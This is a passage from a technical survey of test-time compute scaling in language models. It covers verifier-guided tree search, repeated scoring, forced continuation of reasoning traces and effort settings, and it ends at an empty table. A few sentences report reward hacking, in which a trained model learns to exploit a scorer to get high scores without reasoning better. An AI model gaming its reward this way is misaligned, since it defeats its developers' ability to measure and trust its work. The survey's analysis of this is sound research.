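The puzzle is also close to an ideal case for tree search. The next step depends only on the remaining numbers, and a little arithmetic is often enough to spot a dead end. An ordinary program could try all 3,888 sequences of operations. The experiment shows that search can let a model recover from early mistakes, but few problems have partial solutions this easy to judge.

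### Search on easy and hard mathematics problems

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested search with Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 MATH problems. They first tried a step scorer trained on published human ratings of GPT-4's reasoning steps. Even best-of-n sampling easily exploited the scorer's errors, probably because PaLM 2 writes different solutions from GPT-4. They therefore trained a scorer on PaLM 2's own solutions, estimating the value of each step by having the model finish the solution from there.

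The team sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples. For each level and budget, they found the best strategy on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. Search beat best-of-n most clearly at small budgets. At some budgets, the chosen strategy did almost as well as best-of-n using four times the compute.

The best use of the budget depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easier problems, where the first attempt is often nearly right, having the model revise its answer could work better than drawing independent samples. On harder problems, independent samples or tree search worked better, as they can try different approaches. On the hardest problems, extra inference of any kind helped very little.

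These savings exclude the computation needed to estimate difficulty. Snell and colleagues also tested a version that estimates difficulty from a verifier's scores instead of an answer key, but it still takes 2,048 samples per problem. They note that the search could reuse some of this work. Without such reuse, estimating difficulty could easily take more computation than it saves.

They also compared the small model plus extra inference with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, at equal total FLOPs. The total includes training, so the result depends on how much the models will be used. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, three times as many as generation. If both models train on X tokens and the large one later generates Y tokens, the small model can generate

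14 + 39 · X/Y

times as many tokens for the same total. That is about 400 times as many if training tokens outnumber generated ones by ten to one, but only 18 times as many if the ratio is reversed. With little expected use, extra inference was often the better choice. With heavy use, it remained better on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reports stronger results for tree search, using a method called REBASE on MATH and GSM8K with three open models of 7 and 34 billion parameters. As *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning* (2024) explains, REBASE scores every partial solution with a reward model and divides a fixed number of continuations among them in proportion to the exponential of the score. If three partial solutions score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the search is allowed ten continuations, they get about five, three and two. Beam search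 with a breadth of 2 would drop the lowest-scoring one. REBASE also avoids rollouts, so it uses much less compute than many forms of MCTS.

At equal compute, REBASE beat sampling with a weighted vote for every combination of model and benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached higher accuracy using one-seventh of the compute, and its advantage was larger on harder problems. The compute used for scoring probably doesn't account for a gap this large. A scorer as large as the model, reading each new token once, would roughly double the compute, but a vote weighted by reward scores also needs a scorer.

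*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best search strategy depends heavily on the model, the step scorer and the difficulty of the problem. With the right strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The same search is unlikely to do nearly as well with an unsuitable scorer.

### How good the scorer has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) compared three ways to combine a model that generates solutions with a second model, the discriminator, that judges them: tree search, iterative correction, and reranking, which is best-of-n with the discriminator as the scorer. Tree search and iterative correction needed a discriminator at least 90% accurate to improve much on reranking. This fits the earlier ten-step calculation, in which a checker that passed 10% of wrong steps left only 39% of finished chains correct,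 since a search depends on a series of judgments while reranking judges each answer once. The study also found that with a language model as the discriminator, tree search may gain too little accuracy to justify the time it takes.

More search doesn't necessarily make up for a weak scorer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested searches guided by two kinds of scorer, one trained on final outcomes and one on individual steps. Both searches beat repeated sampling when there were few samples, but repeated sampling eventually overtook them as the number of samples grew. Generating more candidates at each step didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

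Pruning can produce this pattern. Suppose a complete sample is correct 5% of the time on every problem. For the same compute, a guided search finds a correct answer 20% of the time on four fifths of the problems, but its scorer always prunes the correct branch on the remaining fifth.

| Budget, in samples | Coverage of repeated sampling | Coverage of guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% |
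| 4 | 19% | 47% |
| 16 | 56% | 78% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The search has a large advantage at first but can never exceed 80%. A test that stopped at 16 samples would show this advantage without revealing the limit.

The same study found that the losses were worse on difficult problems and on problems unlike those the scorer had trained on. This can be consistent with the REBASE result, in which search helped most on hard problems. A random sample rarely solves a hard problem, so guidance can help more, but the scorer is also more likely to be wrong. Guidance can therefore beat random sampling at small budgets but do worse at large ones. REBASE may also suffer less from scoring errors because it gives some continuations to low-scoring branches.

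### Why DeepSeek abandoned step scorers and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, lists step scorers and MCTS among the company's unsuccessful early attempts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's decisions, step scorers were difficult to use because in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The developers also concluded that a model-based scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to get high scores without reasoning better. Retraining the scorer to keep up would have needed more compute and complicated training.

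For Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the developers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the search had places to branch. They trained both the model and a value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, on the results of the search, then repeated the process. There were far more possible continuations than in a game such as chess. The developers also found it hard to train a good value model, and because this model guides every step, its errors affect everything the search produces.

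This failure was in getting a model to keep improving by training on its own search results. DeepSeek's report acknowledges that MCTS can improve answers at inference time if a good value model already exists. The objection about reward hacking also applies mainly to training, where a model has thousands of updates in which to learn a scorer's weaknesses, although the experiments with reward models showed that a wide search can also find answers that a scorer overrates. Judging an unfinished step is difficult in both training and inference.

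### Scoring the same candidates again

If scores are unreliable, a simple remedy is to score everything several times and average. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how far this helps when a model judges its own solutions. For any pair of one correct and one wrong solution, let p be the probability that the wrong one ranks at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

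p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias. The second is the variance, which is zero when the model ranks the pair the same way every time, whether or not that ranking is correct.

Suppose a single round of scoring gets each of three pairs wrong 30% of the time and a fourth pair wrong 70% of the time, for an average error of 40%. With enough rounds, the first three pairs come out right every time and the fourth comes out wrong every time. The average error falls to 25%, and more rounds can't reduce it further.

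The experiments used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, with 128 candidate solutions per problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By then, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Accuracy stalled at an average of 14.3 points below coverage. On terminal tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in choosing among eight attempts also levelled off below coverage, by about nine points.

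The team's method, SCORPIO, reduced the bias somewhat by shuffling the candidates into random groups of four and having the model score each group together. One competition problem is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, which is 1/576. Of 128 solutions, 45 gave this answer, but 67 gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. The model gave one of these wrong solutions the top mark of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it in random groups. In a recorded example, the model compared the two final answers and noticed the unjustified assumption.

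Using a different judge helped even more in some cases. On programming problems, replacing Qwen's judgments of its own solutions with GPT-OSS-20B's cut the ranking error from 0.23 to 0.13 and raised accuracy from 57.0% to 71.6%. When a model consistently prefers a wrong solution, a stronger model's judgment helps more than another judgment from the same model.

Buvanesh and colleagues then used SCORPIO to guide a search. The model starts up to 128 solutions and pauses after every 2,048 tokens, up to four times. At each pause it scores the unfinished solutions and drops the lowest quarter. If none finishes early, 41 of 128 solutions remain after four pauses, and the model completes these and scores them again to choose an answer. Dropping solutions can save computation. But unlike beam search, the procedure doesn't start new continuations from good partial solutions, so its coverage can't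 exceed that of the original 128.

SCORPIO's baselines were ThinkPRM, a trained step scorer, and DeepConf, which prunes according to the model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities. On AIME 2024, DeepConf made no scoring calls and reached about the same peak accuracy as SCORPIO. On recent programming problems, SCORPIO's peak was 10 points higher than that of the better baseline. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, so a few repeats are worthwhile, even though bias limits how much repeated scoring can help.

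The study's dollar costs are unusually complete, covering generation, every intermediate score and the final selection. The cause of the 10-point advantage is less clear. Each method also chose its final answer differently, so some of the gain on programming may come from that choice rather than from better pruning. ThinkPRM was also at a disadvantage on code because it was trained on mathematics.

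### Planning around a fixed budget

Ordinary MCTS follows the same rule throughout, so it may still be opening new branches when too few tokens remain to complete them. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, make the rule depend on ρ, the share of the token budget that remains. They multiply the exploration term by ρ, so it shrinks as the search proceeds. They also give each unfinished solution a bonus of (1 − ρ) times its depth, measured as a fraction of an answer's usual depth. With 20% of the budget left, a solution halfway to the usual depth gains 0.4. The search also becomes less likely to open new branches as ρ falls.

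The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500, averaged over three runs. Repeated sampling here means best-of-n with the same reward model.

| Model | Tokens per problem | Repeated sampling | Ordinary MCTS | Budget-aware MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 39.3% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30,000 | 45.0% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 63.2% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
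| Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 | 70.2% | 65.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10,000 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30,000 | 76.6% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Ordinary MCTS did worse than repeated sampling in five of the six rows. The budget-aware version beat ordinary MCTS in all six, by 1.3 to 8 points, but its lead over repeated sampling was at most 4.3 points. On 60 AIME problems with 30,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 35.0% with budget-aware MCTS and 30.6% with repeated sampling, a difference of between two and three problems.

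These budgets count only the tokens that the answering model writes. They exclude the compute used by the scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model about as large as two of the three models it guides. Tree search calls the scorer after each new step, while repeated sampling calls it once per complete answer. Counting the scorer's compute would therefore shrink tree search's small advantage over repeated sampling, and might erase it. The comparison between the two versions of MCTS is more reliable, since both use step scores.

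The new search also produced many more correct answers within its trees. With Llama on the AIME problems at the largest budget, 414 of its 899 answers were correct, compared with 48 of 1,039 for repeated sampling. Yet its delivered accuracy was only 10.6%. Most of the correct answers must have come from a few problems, because the search keeps working on branches that already contain an answer. A user needs only one correct answer per problem, though the extra ones could be useful as training data.

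It isn't clear which parts of the new rule matter. In a smaller comparison, a version without the depth bonus beat the full method on Llama at both 10,000 and 30,000 tokens. Nearly all of the scorer's ratings were also close to the minimum or maximum, so the search could filter out bad branches but had little basis for ranking the good ones.

Miyamoto and colleagues report larger gains on university physics. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged over the three budgets rose from 14.7% with repeated sampling to 24.6% with the new search. But no suitable physics scorer existed, so they scored each partial solution by having the model finish it five times and comparing the final answers with the reference answer. The result therefore shows only what the search could achieve with excellent guidance.

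### What theory can guarantee for beam search

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, give what they describe as the first guarantees for how beam search improves with more computation. They study a version without a step scorer. At each step, the search draws N next tokens from the model for every partial solution, estimates each token's probability from how often it appears, and keeps the partial solutions with the highest estimated probability. A reward model then chooses among the finished answers. The budget excludes calls to the reward model, but this matters little here because the reward model scores only the few finished answers.

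If the correct token has a probability of 1/C at each of L steps, complete sampling needs about C^L attempts, as in the ten-step calculation. He and colleagues first show that ordinary beam search can also be wasteful. In a case they construct, it loses the correct answer at least half the time unless N exceeds C²/16, because rare tokens can crowd out the correct one. A token with a one-in-a-million probability that appears once in 100 draws, for example, gets an estimated probability of 1%. The case is extreme, since it requires C to be at least 50 and the number of possible tokens to be much larger than C⁴, which is 6.25 million when C is 50. No current model has a vocabulary that large, although the number of possible sentences at a reasoning step easily exceeds it.

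To fix this, they discard tokens that appear too rarely in the sample. The number of draws needed at each step then grows roughly in proportion to C, and the total budget grows as a power of L instead of exponentially. In a simulation, this filtered search had its largest advantage when a complete sample was correct only 1% of the time. At 30%, ordinary beam search did almost as well when the budget was large enough. The ideal threshold depends on the probability of the correct token, which a user doesn't know, so the team also tested a rule that keeps tokens at least 30% as frequent as the most common one.

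Filtering doesn't remove the risk of a wrong final choice. The bound includes a term for the reward model's errors. This term can grow exponentially with the answer's length, and increasing N doesn't reduce it. He et al. avoid the term in a version that returns the most probable finished answer instead of using a reward model.

Both guarantees assume that the correct partial solution is always more probable than any wrong one of the same length. This condition is very strong because, when two partial solutions differ only in their last token, it implies that the correct token is the most likely one at every step. Always picking the model's most likely token would then produce the correct answer without any search. The theorems are informative only because the search has to estimate probabilities from samples and can't read them from the model. They don't cover problems where the model gives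 a wrong step a higher probability than the correct one. There, a search needs a scorer that can rank the correct step first despite its lower probability.

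## Experiments on longer reasoning traces

A single longer attempt has no selector to catch errors, so the return depends on how well the model detects its own mistakes and stops at the right point. Both abilities depend largely on its training.

### How models learn to write long traces

The main method is again RLVR, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the training of DeepSeek-R1 rewarded the required format as well as correct answers, but the content of the trace had no effect on the reward. Suppose a model attempts the baker problem eight times. In two attempts it rereads the question and reaches the correct answer, 21, while in the other six it answers 63. Training makes everything in the two successful traces more likely, including the rereading. After many such updates, the model works in steps, backtracks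 and corrects itself, although nobody labelled those habits as good.

Under this scheme, a trace that reaches 21 and then checks it four more times gets the same reward as one that stops immediately after reaching 21, so the reward does not directly favor shorter traces.

A smaller model can also learn long reasoning by imitation. Many of the experiments below use the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They take less compute to run than R1, but models trained directly with reinforcement learning may behave differently.

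### Natural length and imposed length

Researchers can control the length of a reasoning trace in several ways. To cap it, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning once the trace reaches a token limit, and the model must answer from the reasoning it has produced so far. To extend it, they block that marker and insert a word such as "Wait". They can also ask for more or less reasoning through the prompt or an effort setting.

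Asking a model in the prompt to limit its reasoning is unreliable if the model hasn't learned to follow such requests. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) told their model how many tokens it could use, and it kept to the limit in only two of five evaluation runs. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

Comparing the long and short traces a model writes freely is easier than controlling trace length, but it can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, short traces are right 90% of the time and long ones 95%. On hard questions, the figures are 30% and 40%. Longer reasoning helps on both. But if 80% of the traces on easy questions are short and 80% of those on hard questions are long, short traces are right 78% of the time overall and long ones only 51%.

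Comparing traces on the same question solves this problem, but a trace may still be long because it went wrong early. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this with a single model. Its accuracy rose when they imposed longer reasoning, but when they instead sampled repeatedly until every trace fit under a limit, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. On one question they inspected, the trace under 4,000 tokens went straight to the right approach, while the one sampled under the 8,000-token limit backtracked a lot. Short natural traces were probably the ones that had started well. Cutting off a trace that started badly wouldn't fix its start, and sampling until a short trace appears can take many tries, an average of 655 per sample at the 3,500-token limit.

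### Early gains from o1 and s1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, focused attention on long reasoning traces. OpenAI published a curve showing that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute, but it kept its method secret, so outsiders couldn't check what had produced the curve. Muennighoff and colleagues report that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500, compared with 44.6% and 85.5% for the earlier o1-preview. These are differences between two models, so they don't measure the return to longer reasoning.

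Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to make a model perform better by reasoning longer. They collected 1,000 difficult questions, paired with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. They then controlled the length of the trained model's traces by capping them or forcing the model to continue. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop when the program inserts "Wait". The model then rereads the word and finds the third r.

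| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Block the end marker twice, insert nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Block it twice, insert "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With more insertions, accuracy on AIME reached 56.7% at about 7,300 tokens and leveled off by the sixth insertion. In total, forced continuation therefore helped the model solve two more of the 30 problems. Blocking the end marker too often could trap the model in repetitive loops.

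Most of the s1 curve lies at shorter lengths, where the program cut the model off. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes such curves largely to this cap on length. If a model needs 4,000 tokens to finish a solution, a cap of 1,000 forces it to guess, and raising the cap improves accuracy until the model can finish. The chart then mainly measures the harm done by interruption, although it looks like a return to extra reasoning. In the same analysis, inserting "Wait" could make a model switch back and forth between answers. Models that had learned to reason longer through reinforcement learning did exceed their earlier peak.

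The s1 team also claimed that serial reasoning scales better than parallel sampling, because a vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct couldn't match s1. But s1 is that model with extra training, so the comparison combines the benefits of the training and of longer traces. When the team applied REBASE tree search to s1 itself, the search scaled better than asking for longer traces. At the largest requested length, s1 overran its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, on 12 of the 30 problems.

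### One long trace or several shorter ones

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed forced continuation much further. They tested three distilled models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy first rose with trace length and then fell. In one case, it rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

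They explain this pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified version, answers follow a bell curve around some centre, and the reward follows another bell curve around the best answer. Suppose the two centres are 2 units apart and the reward curve has a standard deviation of 1. If the answers have a standard deviation of s, the average reward is proportional to

exp(−2/v) / √v, where v = 1 + s²

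The value rises from 0.18 at s = 0.5 to 0.30 at s = 1.7, then falls to 0.12 at s = 8. A little more spread lets some answers reach the rewarded region, but much more scatters them too widely. In the smallest model, the answers did become more varied as the team inserted "Wait".

Ghosal and colleagues' conclusion that the early gains are an illusion doesn't follow. Their calculation holds the centre fixed, so it assumes that further reasoning can't move answers toward the truth. The observed variety fits the theory, but a model that loses track of a problem would also produce more varied answers. And a user who gets 87 correct answers instead of 82 is better off, whatever the mechanism.

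The team proposes dividing the same token budget among several independent traces and voting on the answer. With 16,000 tokens, this was up to 22% more accurate than one extended trace. But the extended trace is a weak baseline, since a trace forced to 16,000 tokens may be far past its best length. In the case above, stopping at 1,100 tokens would recover 17 points without voting and use 93% less computation.

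In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 90 AIME problems to QwQ (a reasoning model from the Qwen team), three distilled R1 models and LIMO, another open reasoning model, and forced each one to continue reasoning 40 times. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the smallest R1 model. For the others, it rose and then oscillated, and successful corrections stopped increasing after about ten continuations. All five models turned wrong answers into right ones less than 10% of the time. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 models kept their original wrong answer in 70% and 72% of cases.

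The same procedure can help one model and harm another. Suppose each continuation corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.04 and spoils a right one with probability 0.02. Accuracy then approaches 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02), or 67%, so a model that starts below 67% improves and one that starts above it gets worse.

| Continuations | Model that starts at 50% | Model that starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
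| 10 | 58% | 74% |
| 40 | 65% | 68% |

Forced continuation therefore raises accuracy only while accuracy is below the level where new errors offset corrections. In real models, accuracy should level off sooner, because the easily corrected answers are fixed first and the rest tend to stay wrong.

Zeng and colleagues also compared serial revision with independent sampling. For the same number of tokens, independent samples raised coverage much more than revisions did, even though a revised trace got credit if any of its successive answers was correct. Serial revision improved the delivered accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter R1 model up to about 10,000 tokens and then stopped helping. Voting over 16 samples from this model gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for two samples, which are too few for voting to help.

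Matching token counts also favours the long trace in this comparison, because the counts leave out the computation needed to reread earlier tokens. A trace of 16,000 tokens involves about 128 million pairs of tokens, while sixteen traces of 1,000 tokens involve 8 million in total.

Since correct traces were shorter on average than wrong ones for the same question, the team tried weighting votes by length. An answer with c votes whose traces average l tokens scores c / log l. Doubling the length from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens lowers the score by only 7%, so with 16 votes the weighting mainly breaks ties. On AIME, it beat the plain vote for three of the five models, by at most 2.2 points, and did slightly worse for the other two. The paper calls this a significant improvement, which seems overstated.

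### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek on tasks they had built expecting longer reasoning to hurt performance. They varied length by asking for a larger reasoning budget and, separately, by sampling five answers per question and ranking them by natural length.

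The simplest task starts with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five irrelevant statements, for instance about the probability that the apple is of a certain variety, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 wrote longer traces, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In these traces, the model started working with the irrelevant numbers, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

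Claude's accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning, so the extra reasoning probably caused the decline. The evidence that longer reasoning harms DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. With five distractors, its accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest natural traces to 30% on its longest, but it did not drop this way when the researchers set the budget. Perhaps the distractors sometimes diverted the model early, making the trace both long and wrong. The results on the study's logic puzzles were similar. Several models did better with larger requested budgets, although longer natural traces on the same puzzles were mostly less accurate.

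Models also failed in different ways. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, but OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. When the question was worded like a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractors, which suggests that it had been responding to the familiar wording and did so less once the distractors obscured it. On a task of predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant features, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

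These tasks show that longer reasoning can cause errors, but not that it usually does. The same team found that accuracy stayed high as traces got longer on four ordinary sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which also contains irrelevant sentences.

### Reasoning past the answer

Extra reasoning can be wasted even when it does no harm. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, Beihang University and ByteDance, 2026) recorded where the correct answer first appeared in each trace, using three models of up to 8 billion parameters on MATH-500. In one example, the model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before stopping. More than half of the correct responses had such extra steps, and the stronger models did little better than the weakest.

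An observer with an answer key can see that the extra steps were unnecessary, but the model doesn't have one. Some of those 452 tokens were checks, and similar checks may correct a wrong first answer in another trace. To show that the steps are wasteful, an experiment has to remove them and test whether accuracy holds.

Huang and colleagues tested a search that keeps several partial traces and prefers those to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token. On 100 MATH problems, keeping four traces raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. The search still uses more computation, because extending four traces to that length takes about 10,400 tokens, three times as many as ordinary sampling.

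Training can avoid this overhead by teaching the model to write shorter traces. During reinforcement learning, the team mixed two responses from a similar search into each group of eight. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 91.6% to 93% on MATH-500 while its responses shrank from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy on AIME 2025 with half the tokens, 9,183 instead of 18,342. These results are better evidence of waste than the position of the first correct answer, at least for small models on competition mathematics. Because retraining can make accuracy level off at far fewer tokens, the point where one model levels off is a poor guide to how many tokens a problem needs.

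### Comparing strategies across open models

Most of these experiments used one or two model families. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond and compared short and long natural traces, separately for easy and hard questions. The table shows accuracy for five of the eight models.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
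| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |

On easy questions, short traces were more accurate for every model. On hard ones, long traces were clearly more accurate for Qwen3-32B and slightly more accurate for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers only used questions with both short and long traces, but difficulty still varies within the easy and hard groups, so some of the remaining differences in accuracy may come from the questions rather than trace length.

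The paper suggests that the training method explains the pattern. It links GRPO, which was used for R1, to models that do best with short traces, and the later method GSPO to Qwen3's better use of long ones. This is possible, but eight models that differ in many other ways aren't enough to show it. The paper also classes the distilled R1 model as benefiting from long traces based on a difference of only one percentage point.

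With up to eight sampled traces per question, voting over all of them was the most dependable strategy for every type of model. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 90.0% with a vote over all the traces, 83.3% with a vote over only the longest, and 40.0% when relying on those that finished first. R1, however, scored higher when relying on the first to finish (86.7%) than with a vote over all the traces (83.3%).

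Stopping early saves time, but it seems to save much less computation than the reported token counts imply. With QwQ-32B, those counts averaged about 10,400 for early stopping and 106,000 for voting. The early-stopping figure apparently leaves out the unfinished traces, since eight traces running in parallel until the first one finishes at around 9,600 tokens would generate about 77,000 tokens in total.

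Beam search, guided only by the model's own probabilities, didn't improve as the researchers kept more partial answers, and R1 and QwQ-32B got sharply worse with more than two. This is hard to reconcile with the gains in the ByteDance study, whose search also relies on the model's probabilities. The two teams used different models, problems and stopping rules, and neither tested the other's method.

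### Effort settings in 2026

Developers now let users adjust how long a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. A higher setting generally produces longer reasoning, but the length still depends on the model's response to each question. Settings can also differ in method in ways that are not clear from their names. Raschka notes that Ultra uses about the same effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents, so its budget is partly parallel.

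*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on that model, reports that raising the effort setting smoothly increased both output length and accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. In coding agents, higher effort always produced more tokens but was only weakly associated with higher accuracy. The effect also depended on the software around the model, so a "high" setting doesn't correspond to a fixed token budget. On one coding benchmark, the model used few extra tokens at higher effort inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and its accuracy barely changed. In DeepSeek's own minimal software, its accuracy started lowest and rose the most, with the largest increase in tokens.

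An effort setting has an advantage over sorting natural traces for measuring returns, because the same model answers the same questions at each level. It also avoids artificially extending a trace when the model was about to stop. That may be why these curves look smoother than those from forced continuation, although the models are also newer and stronger.

### Why longer reasoning stops helping

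*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that accuracy stays high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at almost any natural trace length. Length matters mainly on questions the model solves some of the time, where accuracy is highest when the trace is about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. A benchmark curve can therefore level off because few such questions remain. This fits s1's result on MATH-500, where accuracy was already 93% and adding "Wait" did not improve it. A shortage of these questions can't explain a decline in accuracy, because the model would still solve the ones it already could.

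Distraction can explain a decline in accuracy, and Gema and colleagues observed it in the traces, but it requires something distracting in the prompt. The small models whose reasoning Ghosal and colleagues extended to 16,000 tokens also lost accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems, where Gema and colleagues saw no decline with prompted budgets. Those losses more likely come from the models repeatedly reconsidering an answer they had already finished.

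Mistakes that the model doesn't catch limit long solutions in another way. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five distilled R1 models four simple tasks whose size they could set exactly, such as adding up to 500 numbers. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem, toward a floor:

accuracy = floor + (start − floor) · e^(−n/ν)

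Here n is the number of items and ν is the scale of the decline. For addition, ν was about 26 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 364 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If accuracy started at 100% and had a floor of zero, these values would give 2% and 76% accuracy on a sum of 100 numbers. The same decline would occur if each number carried an independent risk of an uncorrected error, about 3.7% for the small model and 0.3% for the large one.

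Correct solutions also got longer as problems grew. In the task of finding the item at a given position in a list, doubling the list made correct solutions 43% to 48% longer. Long traces and low accuracy therefore appear together in these data even though nobody imposed a length, and the study can't show whether more reasoning would have helped. Larger models solved larger problems but didn't reach the answer in fewer tokens.

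A model has more trouble correcting a misread question than a slip in arithmetic, because it may reread its own trace and repeat the misreading. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' experiment, in which the larger distilled models never changed about 70% of their wrong answers. It also helps explain why independent samples did better there, since a new attempt doesn't start from the earlier mistake.

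Training also limits how long a model's reasoning traces get, and this limit differs between models. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems that require increasingly deep chains of deductions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two others stayed below 20,000 tokens at every depth. Qwen3.6-27B wrote its longest traces at depths of 8 to 10, then settled at about 40,000 tokens on deeper problems. That was only half of the 82,000 it was allowed, so raising the token limit would probably change nothing. Kimi-K2.6 also wrote less once problems passed a certain depth, while Qwen3.5 kept writing more.

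Limits set in training are the best of these explanations for why forcing a model to keep reasoning soon stops helping or does harm, while raising its effort setting gives smoother gains. Because of these limits, the plateaus of 2025 are also a poor guide to later models, some of which developers now run on budgets of millions of tokens.

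## Evaluations of frontier models and agents at large budgets

The widest set of measurements at budgets this large comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also included earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens. The combined data cover 12 models.

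The model can run code on three of the five main benchmarks: TerminalBench (tasks at a computer terminal), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics with answers that a program can check). The other two provide no tools. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and a grading model scores the answers against doctors' criteria.

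After each submission in a run, the model received a prompt to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach, up to 999 times. Whenever the text in a run exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary, so the run's total length could exceed the model's context window. A second model ended the run if at least three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on correctness and five times without.

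### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares the largest budget in the study with the usual budget in published evaluations, or with the top of the range where published budgets vary. The last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
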